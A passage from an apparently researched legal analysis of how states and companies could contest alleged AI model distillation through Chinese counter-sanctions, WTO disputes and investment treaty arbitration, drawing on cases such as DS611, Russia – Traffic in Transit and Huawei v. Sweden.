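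The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is harsher. It applies when another country uses its own law to contain China or takes discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. The government may then freeze the property of anyone who took part in deciding or carrying out those measures, refuse them visas and forbid people in China to deal with them. It can extend these sanctions to their families and to organisations they run. Article 7 makes these decisions final, so targets cannot appeal to a Chinese court. However, regulations of March 2025 let a target ask the government to lift the sanctions by showing that it has corrected its conduct.

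Article 12 of the law forbids anyone to carry out another country's discriminatory measures against a Chinese company, and it lets a company harmed by them sue for damages in a Chinese court. Suppose State A sanctions Beta and State B has a law like China's. A cloud provider with customers in both countries would have to choose between State A's penalties for serving Beta and a lawsuit in State B for refusing.

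China can also use export controls. On 22 June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The official announcement cited national security and non-proliferation. According to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said separately that the measure followed the American decision to add more Chinese companies to the military list, which the Pentagon had published 12 days earlier. Like American export controls, the ban also applies abroad, and it forbids people in other countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods to the ten organisations.

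American AI companies sell little in China, so putting them on a list would cost them little. According to Just Security, retaliation through critical minerals would likely be more serious.

### Judging one's own case

The case for national measures is that no other remedy is available soon. State A could list Beta without State B's consent or waiting for a treaty or tribunal. Even a moderate cut in Beta's computing power could slow the development of its next model, which is probably worth more to Alpha than damages in ten years. Governments can also act on intelligence that they would not give to a foreign judge.

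Outsiders therefore learn very little from the result. DeepSeek's absence from the list does not mean that the evidence was weak, and a listing next spring might only mean that trade talks had gone badly. A "reasonable cause" test is acceptable for a precaution, such as holding back a chip shipment while officials investigate, but it is a poor basis for publicly accusing one company of stealing from another, because nobody independent has tested the evidence and the accused may not have seen it. H.R. 8283 would improve on this by requiring an unclassified report on the methods and the companies. Combining that report with the advance notice that *Hesai* requires would delay State A by only a few weeks, except where it could show that Beta was about to destroy evidence.

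Listing Beta would not take N off the internet or oblige anyone in State C to stop using it. State B could respond within days by listing Alpha under an equally vague test. A banned company that had invested in State A might also have a claim under an investment treaty, but the two governments would still disagree about whether N came from M.

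## Trade claims at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva, which oversees TRIPS, hears complaints between its member governments. A government can complain only that another member has broken a WTO agreement, so a panel could not hear a general claim that N is stolen. However, State B could challenge a ban that State A has put on N, or State A could complain that State B does not protect Alpha's trade secrets. No government appears to have brought either complaint over an AI model.

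### State B challenges a ban on N

Suppose State A forbids anyone on its territory to download, sell or host N. Whether the ban breaks WTO rules depends partly on whether N is a good or a service, because separate treaties cover goods (GATT) and services (GATS).

A portable drive containing N's weights is a good. Paid access to a copy of N running in State B is a service, most likely a computer service supplied across a border. A download is harder to classify. WTO members have argued since the late 1990s about whether software, music and books sent over the internet are goods, services or something else. In 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which let them leave the question open. That agreement has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A separate e-commerce agreement among 67 members is unlikely to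 settle the matter for everyone soon. In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned its standing in the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

State B would do best to rely on both treaties, since earlier rulings have accepted that one measure can break both. The duties are not the same:

| Duty | If N is a good | If N is a service |
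|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment: treat State B no worse than any other country | Applies | Applies, unless State A has listed an exemption |
| Market access: no bans or quotas | Applies to all goods | Applies only in sectors that State A has promised to open |
| National treatment: treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones | Applies | Applies only in those sectors, within any limits State A has listed |

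A complete ban is easiest to attack as a denial of market access. In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua challenged American laws against remote betting. The United States argued that it had never meant to open that sector, but the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, rejected the argument. It held that a complete ban on a service amounts to a quota of zero, which breaks a promise to open the sector. The United States has also promised to open computer services almost without limits, so a ban on paid access to a Chinese model would be open to the same challenge.

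The other two duties concern discrimination, and State B would have to compare N with "like" models. State A would break the most-favoured-nation duty if it banned N but admitted a similar unauthorised derivative from State C. It would break the national treatment duty if it banned N but let its own companies publish a similar derivative. State A would argue that N differs from lawful models because it was derived from M. But that concerns how Beta made N, and panels compare goods mainly by their properties, uses, customs classification and what buyers think of them. If N and an independently trained model perform the same tasks equally well, a panel may well call them like products.

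State A could also concede the breach and plead a general exception. Both treaties let a member take measures necessary to enforce its own lawful rules, such as those against deceptive practices, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily. The evidence of descent would matter a great deal, because State A would have to show that the ban enforces its trade-secret law against a model made in breach of that law. It would also have to show that the ban is necessary, which is difficult when anyone can download the weights from a server abroad. The United States failed with this exception in 1989. A panel found that Section 337 treated imported goods accused of infringing patents worse than domestic goods, whose cases went to ordinary courts.

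### State A complains about trade-secret protection

Article 39 of TRIPS sets out which secrets State B must protect, and other articles set out what its courts must be able to do about them. These enforcement articles are more useful to State A if State B has a good law on paper:

- Article 41 requires procedures that allow effective action against infringement, with remedies that are quick enough to prevent it and strong enough to deter more of it.
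- Article 42 requires civil courts to be open to right holders.
- Article 43 requires courts to have the power to make a party hand over evidence it controls, once the other side has presented what it reasonably can and has specified what is missing.
- Articles 44 and 45 require courts to have the power to order a party to stop infringing and to award damages.
- Article 50 requires courts to have the power to act quickly to stop an infringement or preserve evidence.

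Alpha needs Articles 43 and 50 most, to obtain Beta's training data. But Article 41 does not oblige State B to set up special courts or give intellectual property cases more resources than others, so State A cannot complain merely that State B's courts are slow for everyone. Article 61 requires criminal penalties only for deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. State A therefore cannot use TRIPS to demand that State B prosecute Beta for taking trade secrets.

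The best guide to such a complaint is the European Union's case against China, DS611. It concerned standard-essential patents, which a company must use to make, for example, a 5G phone. Phone makers and patent owners often disagree about the fee for using these patents, and Chinese courts had begun to forbid patent owners to sue elsewhere while a Chinese case was going on. In *Xiaomi v. InterDigital*, a court in Wuhan ordered the American patent owner InterDigital not to enforce an injunction it had sought in Delhi, and not to seek injunctions or a ruling on the fee anywhere in the world. Patent owners who disobeyed such orders faced daily fines.

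No Chinese law spelled out this practice, so the EU had to prove that an unwritten policy existed. The arbitrators who heard the appeal explained how in their award, the WTO's *China* (2025). A complainant has to show that the policy is attributable to the other state and what exactly it contains. If the complaint is about a general rule, it must also show that the rule applies generally and will probably continue. China did not contest attribution. For the rest, the EU relied on three kinds of evidence:

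1. Chinese courts had issued five similar orders at around the same time.
2. Higher courts had held up some of these orders as model cases.
3. The Supreme People's Court had promoted the practice, and a committee of the national legislature had endorsed it.

China objected that this added nothing to the written laws and judgments, but the arbitrators agreed with the panel that the evidence as a whole showed a policy and not just several judges thinking alike.

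The panel had nevertheless rejected the EU's main claims, reasoning that TRIPS requires each member to protect intellectual property only in its own legal system. The arbitrators reversed this finding. They held that a member cannot "give effect" to the agreement, as Article 1.1 requires, while frustrating the protection that other members give in their own territories. On that reading, the Chinese policy violated patent owners' rights under Article 28. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) called the interpretation a significant departure from the established reading of Article 1.1 and argued that it threatens countries' freedom to set their own policy.

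This precedent may not support State A's claim. The Chinese orders stopped patent owners from suing abroad, but Alpha could still sue Beta in State A if State B supported Beta or ignored what it does. The precedent would fit if a court in State B ordered Alpha to drop its lawsuit in State A. The EU also lost on Article 44. The arbitrators held that the article concerns whether judges have the power to issue an injunction, and the Chinese orders left foreign judges' powers intact even if they discouraged patent owners from seeking injunctions. State A's claim would probably fail for a similar reason if a judge in State B had the power to order Beta to produce its training data but declined to use it in one case.

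The method of proving an unwritten policy is more useful. If State B's courts had dismissed ten distillation cases on the same thin reasoning, and its supreme court had praised the judgments, State A could argue that State B had a policy of not protecting these secrets. The arbitrators agreed that the burden of proof for an unwritten measure is high, and Alpha's lawsuit alone would not meet it. State A could still challenge the judgment in Alpha's case as a measure in its own right, as the EU did with the five orders.

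The EU also won on transparency. China broke Article 63 by not publishing the decision in *Xiaomi v. InterDigital* and by not being ready to answer a question about its rules. State A could begin the same way, by sending State B written questions about its trade-secret rules and leading judgments. This would take little effort and could show how State B's courts treat such cases, but Article 63 does not cover Beta's internal records.

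China told the WTO that it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice that the Supreme People's Court issued on 23 September 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy* (2026), the EU is still monitoring compliance because it is hard to verify that an unwritten policy has ended. One encouraging aspect of DS611 is that China lost and, by its own account, complied within about two months.

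### From consultations to a final ruling

A complaint starts with consultations, in which the two governments try to settle it. If they fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member, to set up a panel. Panels usually have three experts. The body must set one up by its second meeting on the request unless every member objects, including the complainant. It adopts panel reports by the same rule, so the respondent can delay a case but cannot veto it. The table lists the official time limits beside the dates in DS611, which opened on 18 February 2022, according to Dacheng's *EU v China*.

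| Step | Time limit | DS611 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant can ask for a panel | Began with a request on 18 February 2022 |
| Setting up the panel | Second meeting at which the request is on the agenda | 27 January 2023 |
| Panel report | Six months as a rule, and nine at most until it goes to all members | Given to the two parties on 21 February 2025 |
| Appeal | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most | 22 April to 21 July 2025, before arbitrators |
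| Compliance | A reasonable period, with 15 months as a guideline | Court notice on 23 September 2025 |

The panel took more than two years, and the appeal took 90 days. The case lasted three years and five months from the request for consultations to the award, long enough for Beta to release several successors to N.

A party that loses before a panel can also prevent the report from becoming binding by appealing, because WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal, but it has had none since November 2020 because the United States blocks every attempt to appoint them. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the hundredth refusal. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void" because it never ends. The losing party does not need good grounds to appeal and does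 not have to comply in the meantime.

Some WTO members have agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal between participants. In DS611, the EU asked the panel to suspend its work shortly before the report was due to go to all WTO members, then appealed to the arbitrators. Arbitration awards do not need adoption by the Dispute Settlement Body, so neither party could block the award.

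The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) reached 62 WTO members and 60.4 percent of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU and China both take part, so an EU complaint against China over a European model could end in a binding award. The United States is not among the participants named in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). In a case between the United States and China, the losing side could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal, unless the two had agreed to arbitrate that case. In earlier disputes between them, the United States appealed this way in January 2023 against a report on its metal tariffs, and China did so that September against a report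 on the duties it had imposed in response.

Reform is unlikely to help soon. Members missed their own deadline of the end of 2024 for repairing dispute settlement. Ministers spent a day on WTO reform in Yaoundé in March 2026 without a meaningful outcome. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), updated in September, found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. Positions had converged only on better access for developing countries, and some differences remained on that too.

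### What a panel can review when a state pleads security

State A would probably defend a ban on N as a matter of national security. The security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property, reproduced in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), are nearly identical. Each lets a member withhold information whose disclosure it considers harmful to its essential security, and take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The list for goods and intellectual property covers nuclear materials, the arms trade and other supplies for the military, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The list for services leaves out the arms trade but includes services that supply the military, and members must report measures taken under it to a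 WTO council.

The dispute is about how much discretion the words "which it considers" give the government. For more than two decades no WTO panel had to decide this. Then Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory. Russia did not defend the restrictions themselves but argued that the panel had no power to examine them once Russia had invoked security.

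The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) held that it could review whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. It described an emergency as armed or latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic differences between states were not enough unless they gave rise to defence or public-order interests. A government could define its own essential security interests, in good faith, and decide which measures were necessary. The panel would check only that the measures were plausibly linked to those interests. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) reported that Russia met the test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

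*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property* (2020) is closer to a dispute over models because it was about TRIPS. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017. Qatar's sports broadcaster beIN could not find Saudi lawyers to represent it, and the pirate service beoutQ was rebroadcasting its programmes. Qatar complained that the Saudi authorities had obstructed beIN and had not prosecuted the pirates. The panel reviewed the same points as the panel in the Russian case. It accepted that there was an emergency and that preventing Saudi lawyers from representing a Qatari company was plausibly connected to that emergency. It rejected the defence for the failure to prosecute, because charging the pirates would not have required dealing with Qatar and their piracy also harmed companies from other countries.

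In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in five cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged the tariffs on steel and aluminium that President Trump imposed in 2018. Those panels held that they could review whether an emergency existed, and found that worldwide overcapacity in metals was not grave enough to be one. The fifth case, usually called *US – Origin Marking*, arose after Beijing's crackdown on Hong Kong, when the United States required the territory's exports to the United States to be marked "China" and Hong Kong challenged the rule. The panel also reviewed the facts, and said that an emergency means a breakdown, or nearly one, in relations between states. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about human rights but noted that trade and cooperation with Hong Kong had largely continued.

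WTO members adopted only one of the seven panel reports on the security exception, the one on Russia. Saudi Arabia appealed the report in its case, and the United States appealed the reports in all five of its cases, to an Appellate Body that could not hear the appeals. Those six reports are not binding, but all seven panels agreed that governments do not have complete discretion to invoke the exception, and a later panel would probably agree.

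The United States rejects this view. In March 2026, in its paper *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asked members to agree on an official interpretation of all three exceptions. Under its proposal, each government would decide both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel would only note that the government had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the American argument that litigation over essential security is "futile", because no member would withdraw a measure it considers vital.

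There is some truth in this, since the United States did not withdraw its metal tariffs after losing, but it is a weak interpretation of the text. Ukraine pointed out in the Russian case that a list of circumstances would serve no purpose if governments had total discretion. In the same case, China accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim, but it urged extreme caution and referred to each member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. China could later use those words to defend a measure of its own.

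In December 2024, the Biden administration suggested a compromise in which a state harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, seeking compensation for lost trade benefits without alleging that anyone broke a rule. It is unclear from the March proposal whether the Trump administration still supports this.

The American interpretation would also work against the United States as a claimant. If State A complained under TRIPS that State B does not protect trade secrets, State B could say that Beta's work is vital to its security, and the panel would have to end its review. Under the Saudi ruling, State B would instead have to show an emergency and explain how its failure to protect a foreign company's secrets related to that emergency. Even then, State B could refuse to give the panel Beta's records if it considered them sensitive, because the clause on withholding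 information is not limited to listed circumstances.

### A ban justified by alleged descent

If State A raised a security defence, its relations with State B would matter more than whether N was derived from M. If the two states had broken off relations, a panel would probably accept that an emergency existed, and State A would need to show only a plausible link between the ban and its security. It could argue that N, whatever its origin, can help hackers attack power stations and lacks M's safeguards. If the states were trading normally and their dispute was about false accounts, even conclusive proof that N was derived from M would not establish an emergency.

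The United States would struggle to show an emergency with China under the standard in the Hong Kong case. The two countries still trade on a huge scale, and in September Xinhua reported a commerce ministry statement that their presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI. The "heightened tension" standard from the Russian case is looser, and American lawyers could cite military rivalry as well as distillation. Showing that Chinese companies are catching up would not be enough, because that is an economic difference.

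The other circumstances on the list fit the ban on N no better. Banning N in State A does not interrupt supplies to State B's army, which can download the weights at home. An export control on M could fit much more easily if State A were trying to keep M away from that army.

A panel might also ask what the ban is meant to protect. A ban that keeps N off government networks and out of power stations has an obvious link to security. If State A's officials had said that they were protecting Alpha's revenue, the link would be much weaker, even during an emergency. The general exception for enforcing domestic law better suits a ban meant to protect revenue, but State A would then have to prove that N descends from M and that making N broke State A's law.

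### China's complaint about chip controls

The closest case, DS615, concerns the chips used to train models. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. China requested consultations on 12 December. Its request, published by the WTO as *United States* (2022), covers services and technologies as well as goods. GATT forbids most bans on exports as well as imports, so export controls can violate it. According to *Trade* (Kanth 2022), China accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far.

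Taiwan and Russia asked to join China's consultations with the United States, which a member with a substantial trade interest can do if the respondent agrees. The United States refused Russia on 9 February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, as Taipei Times (2023) reported. In its reply to Taiwan, the Office of the US Trade Representative repeated its position that the WTO cannot review national security issues. China does not appear to have asked for a panel since then, though it still can. It could probably win on whether the controls are reviewable, since seven panels have now found that such measures are, but the United States could block that report too by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

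## Investor claims against bans on alleged derivatives

If State A bans N, Beta may be able to sue State A without asking State B to bring a case. It would rely on an investment treaty, in which two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay for property they take. Most of these treaties also let an investor take the host state to arbitration. The states offer to arbitrate in advance, and the investor accepts in writing when it has a complaint.

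Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) shows how an investor brings a claim. The Chinese telecoms company complained that Sweden had shut it out of the country's 5G networks. On 31 December 2020 it wrote to the Swedish government, accepting the offer of arbitration in the investment treaty between China and Sweden, which required three months for negotiation. In January 2022 Huawei filed its request with ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, and paid a fee of $25,000. It proposed that each side appoint one arbitrator and that the parties agree on a president.

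Beta would be the claimant and State A the respondent, so State A would raise N's descent from M as a defence. Tribunals normally award money rather than order a state to repeal a law, so even a complete win for Beta would not put N back on the market.

### Finding a treaty

The United States and China have no investment treaty in force, so a Chinese developer cannot bring a treaty claim directly against an American ban. The two countries began negotiating a treaty in 2008 and stopped in early 2017. European governments are more exposed to such claims because 26 EU member states have investment treaties with China, according to a count by the legal scholar Gáspár-Szilágyi.

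Several of China's treaty partners restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products in 2025:

| State | Restriction | Published reason | Treaty with China, and what an investor can arbitrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January: the data protection authority forbade DeepSeek to process Italian users' data | Privacy | 1985: only the amount of compensation for expropriation |
| Australia | February: no DeepSeek on federal government devices | Security | 1988: as for Italy. A 2015 trade agreement adds discrimination |
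| Canada | February: no DeepSeek on many government devices | Privacy | 2012: breaches of most of the treaty's duties |
| South Korea | February to April: no new downloads of the app | Privacy | 2007: investment disputes in general |
| Germany | June: Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google | Data transfers to China | 2003: investment disputes in general |
| Czech Republic | July: no DeepSeek products in public administration | Cyber security | 2005: investment disputes in general |

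None of these measures is based on an allegation that DeepSeek's models are derived from American ones, and no government appears to have banned a model for that reason. Italy's privacy order doesn't stop an Italian company from running DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers, because no data goes to China, but a ban based on derivation would have to cover those copies too. Investor claims against the bans on government devices would be weak, since a government can generally choose what software its own staff use.

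Italy and Australia have an advantage because China's treaties from before the late 1990s usually allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. Tribunals disagree about whether such treaties also let them decide if an expropriation took place. One tribunal accepted such a case against Peru in 2009. Another declined in 2023 to hear a claim against China by two Singapore mining companies under a 1985 treaty, according to the list of treaty cases kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

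An investor whose treaty offers narrow protection may try to use its most-favoured-nation clause to claim better terms from another treaty. Many investment treaties contain such a clause, as do the WTO agreements. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court ruled that the clause can cover dispute resolution. The investor could therefore use a Stockholm arbitration institute that only another treaty offered, according to the court's *An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent* (2026). Tribunals elsewhere remain markedly divided on this, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different*. Using a different institution is also a smaller step than extending a clause about compensation to cover unfair treatment.

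A company can also invest through a country with a better treaty. A Chinese developer could own its American business through Singapore, whose trade agreement with the United States allows investor claims, though the United States can deny the agreement's benefits to a foreign-owned company with no real business in Singapore. The developer would have to set this up before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and then sued Australia over plain cigarette packaging. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company restructured.

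### What counts as an investment

Even if State A and State B have a treaty with a broad arbitration clause, Beta needs an investment in State A to bring a claim. The treaty between China and Sweden covers "every kind of asset", including shares, claims to money, copyrights and technical processes, but only if the investor invested it in the other state's territory and in accordance with that state's laws. The ICSID Convention separately requires an "investment" but doesn't define the term. Many tribunals look for a commitment of money or other resources that lasts for some time and carries some risk.

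A subsidiary in State A with staff and servers, selling N to local companies, would almost certainly qualify. Beta would probably still be protected if it held the shares through a company in a third country. Huawei owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company, and Sweden argued that the treaty protected only direct investments by Chinese companies. The tribunal wrote in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023) that the treaty's text did not appear to limit protection to a particular structure. But it was only deciding whether to hear the objection separately, so its final ruling could differ.

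Beta's position is much weaker if customers in State A pay to query N on servers in State B, because that looks like exporting. In 2013 a tribunal held that the Canadian drug maker Apotex had no investment in the United States, even though it had spent heavily on applications to sell its medicines there, because it made them in Canada for export. A long contract with a customer in State A would help Beta a little, since many treaties list claims to payment among the assets that can count as investments, but tribunals rarely treat ordinary sales as investments.

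Weights that anyone may download are the hardest to protect as an investment under a treaty. Beta neither spends nor earns anything in State A when someone there downloads N. It could argue that its copyright in the weights is the investment, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects numbers produced by a training algorithm. Beta would therefore have the most difficulty challenging a ban on downloading N, which is the ban State A would most need to keep N out.

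Such a ban would hurt companies in State A that had built products on N. They could not use the treaty against their own government, but they might have a claim in its courts. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the network operator TDC NET $12 million for the removal of its Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). The court held that the removal had gone beyond regulation.

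### Fair treatment, discrimination and expropriation

Investors most often win under the promise of "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals look for arbitrary decisions, a lack of due process, and broken assurances that the investor had relied on. Beta would have a good argument if State A banned N overnight, kept the lineage test secret and refused to hear Beta's reply. Its argument about broken assurances would be weak unless State A had earlier approved N.

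Discrimination claims compare Beta with investors in similar circumstances. If two companies in State A had also trained models on M's answers without permission, and State A banned only N, Beta would have a strong case. State A could defend treating N differently from an independently trained model more easily than it could at the WTO, because investment tribunals also consider whether a government had a sound regulatory reason for the difference, and unauthorised copying may be such a reason.

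Expropriation is difficult to show without a formal seizure. The measure has to destroy nearly all of an investment's value, so a subsidiary that can still sell Beta's other models has probably not lost enough. Tribunals also generally accept that a state need not pay for the effects of good-faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate regulation. Philip Morris lost an expropriation claim over Uruguay's cigarette packet rules on that ground in 2016. The claim would be stronger if the ban forced Beta to close a subsidiary that sold only N.

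### Huawei v. Sweden

Huawei's claim is the closest precedent for a ban on Chinese technology. On 20 October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator, PTS, set conditions for companies bidding for 5G frequencies. They could not install new equipment from Huawei or its Chinese competitor ZTE in the central functions of their 5G networks, and had to remove any already there by 1 January 2025. Huawei says the decision excludes it for the licences' 25-year term.

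Huawei makes all three kinds of claim. It says Sweden favoured domestic companies. Sweden's treaty with China has no rule on this, so Huawei uses a most-favoured-nation clause to rely on one in Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong. It also calls the decision arbitrary, disproportionate and opaque, and says Sweden expropriated its business without compensation. It estimated lost revenue of 5.2 billion kronor, about $570 million, for 2021 to 2025. Lost revenue is usually more than lost profit, so Huawei would probably receive much less even if it won completely.

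Sweden had based the ban on advice from its security police and armed forces. Huawei replied that this advice gave no particulars and that the company had had no security incidents in 20 years in the country. In 2021 a Stockholm court upheld the ban, holding that only the security police and the military had a full picture of the threats, according to The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban*. An appeals court also upheld it in June 2022, according to Mukherjee (2022), *Swedish court upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G gear*. These judgments do not bind the arbitrators, because the Swedish courts applied Swedish and EU law and the tribunal applies the treaty.

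Sweden also argued in the arbitration that Huawei never had a right to supply 5G equipment, and that China had not authorised the company to invest in 5G, as the treaty's definition of a Chinese investor might require. The tribunal noted that a Chinese agency had approved Huawei's Swedish business in 2004 and that the approval covered wireless technologies broadly. It decided to consider the objections together with the rest of the case. A Chinese AI developer relying on this treaty should therefore check what Beijing has authorised it to do abroad.

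The tribunal held its hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set deadlines of May 2025 for the last written arguments and June 2025 for submissions on costs. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending in July 2026.

Huawei is much more established in Sweden than most AI developers are abroad. It opened a research office there in 2000 and employed more than 300 research engineers and consultants. In another way, Beta's case would be easier than Huawei's. Sweden relied on what Huawei's equipment might make possible in future, which is almost impossible to disprove, whereas a ban on N for descending from M would rest on a factual claim about the past.

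### Security clauses

State A's defence would depend heavily on the wording of the treaty, as the dispute over a cancelled Indian satellite contract shows. In 2005 the Indian company Devas agreed to lease satellite capacity from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. The government cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for the armed forces, railways and other public uses. Devas's foreign shareholders sued India under two treaties.

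| | *CC/Devas v. India* (2016) | *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | India–Mauritius | India–Germany |
| Security clause | Protects action "directed to" essential security interests | Protects restrictions "to the extent necessary" for those interests |
| Ruling on the defence | The majority accepted it for 60 percent of the spectrum | The tribunal rejected it |
| Compensation, before interest | About $111 million | About $93 million |

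In *CC/Devas*, the majority asked only whether India had cancelled the spectrum contract for security purposes. It estimated how much of the spectrum was for the military, and India had to pay for the rest. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal gave India some latitude in judging its own security needs but still asked whether cancelling the contract was necessary to meet them. India had mixed military needs with civilian ones and could not show that the cancellation was necessary. The president of that tribunal, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, also presides in *Huawei v. Sweden*.

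A ban on N could have mixed purposes too. If State A wanted both to keep N out of power stations and to protect Alpha's revenue, a clause like the one in *CC/Devas* might excuse the part of the ban that served the first purpose and leave State A to pay compensation for the part that served the second. Under the German wording, State A would have to explain why a ban limited to power stations and government networks was not enough.

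China's newer investment treaties make a ban easier to defend. Its 2012 treaties with Canada, and with Japan and South Korea, let a state take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security in listed circumstances, much like the WTO exceptions. Many of China's older treaties have no security clause. Under those, a state can still plead necessity under general international law, but it must show that the ban was its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hardly any ban would pass that test if people could download the model elsewhere.

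A state without a useful clause can still win on the ordinary standard of fair treatment. *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) concerned an Egyptian company that had funded a new Canadian mobile network and then sought full control of it. Canada began a national security review, and the company withdrew its application and later sold its stake. It complained that the review had been arbitrary and secretive. The tribunal gave Canada considerable deference on security and dismissed the claims. State A would cite this case if it had to keep intelligence about Beta secret. However, reviewing who may control a phone network is a more familiar use of security powers than banning a model because it derives from another.

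### What a tribunal would decide about descent

A tribunal could probably decide Beta's claim without ruling on whether N derives from M. Investment tribunals examine how a government acted on what it knew, and are reluctant to redo technical findings. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company disputed the science behind California's ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal was satisfied that California had relied on serious university research and had opened it to peer review and public hearings. The tribunal in *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), which concerned a pesticide, took the same approach and said it was not its job to second-guess the scientific decisions of specialised regulators.

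State A would therefore want a lineage test with a known false positive rate, an examiner independent of Alpha, and a record showing that Beta had a chance to reply. A match between the weights at a p-value of 10^-308 would easily justify a ban. A similarity score like the one in the Pangu dispute, without scores for unrelated models, might not be enough. If State A only repeated Alpha's accusation, a tribunal could find the ban arbitrary even if N is a derivative.

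Descent would matter more if State A argued that the treaty does not protect Beta because Beta invested illegally. Tribunals have dismissed claims by investors who obtained their investments through fraud. State A could say that N is the core of Beta's business there and that Beta made N through 20,000 false accounts. Beta would answer that it set up its subsidiary lawfully and that any wrong to Alpha happened elsewhere. Tribunals usually confine this objection to how the investor made the investment, so Beta has the better argument unless it contributed N to the subsidiary. In that case, the tribunal might have to decide where N came from before it could hear the claim. Descent could also reduce the damages, since Alpha might have stopped Beta from selling N even without the ban.

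Beta would take a risk by suing, because the tribunal could order it to produce its training records. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 4* (2023) required Huawei to hand over unredacted versions of several contracts. If a party refuses to produce documents, arbitrators can assume that the documents would have hurt its case. State A has no comparable way to obtain Beta's records in the proceedings described so far, but only Beta can start an investor claim, and a developer whose records would hurt its case would probably not sue.

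### Claims so far, and the UN's reform plans

No investor claim over a ban on an AI model appears to be public. UNCTAD's list of investment disputes includes no such claim by a Chinese investor, but the latest Chinese claim on it dates from 2024, and some arbitrations stay confidential. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) still treats AI regulation as an area where companies may bring claims in future.

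UN negotiators are drafting statutes for a standing investment tribunal and a separate appellate tribunal, which could change how such a case is decided. Under a 2025 UNCITRAL draft, member states would elect the judges, so Beta could no longer choose one of the people deciding its claim. The losing party could also appeal. Today it can only seek to have an ICSID award annulled, on narrow grounds that exclude ordinary mistakes of law. An appeal might not have reconciled the two Indian awards, because the treaties were worded differently. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that the tribunals' jurisdiction and the grounds of appeal were unresolved in March, and that the delegations had not committed their states to joining.

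The next test may be the dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency supply law against Nexperia, alleging improper transfers of intellectual property among other things, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* concludes that Wingtech appears to meet the conditions for a claim under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, so the main question would be whether the measure was lawful. The government described the measure as a precaution against knowledge leaking, and a state that banned N on suspicion would have to defend a similar argument. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Wingtech puts the damage at more than $8 billion, though legal experts doubt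 that it would get full compensation.

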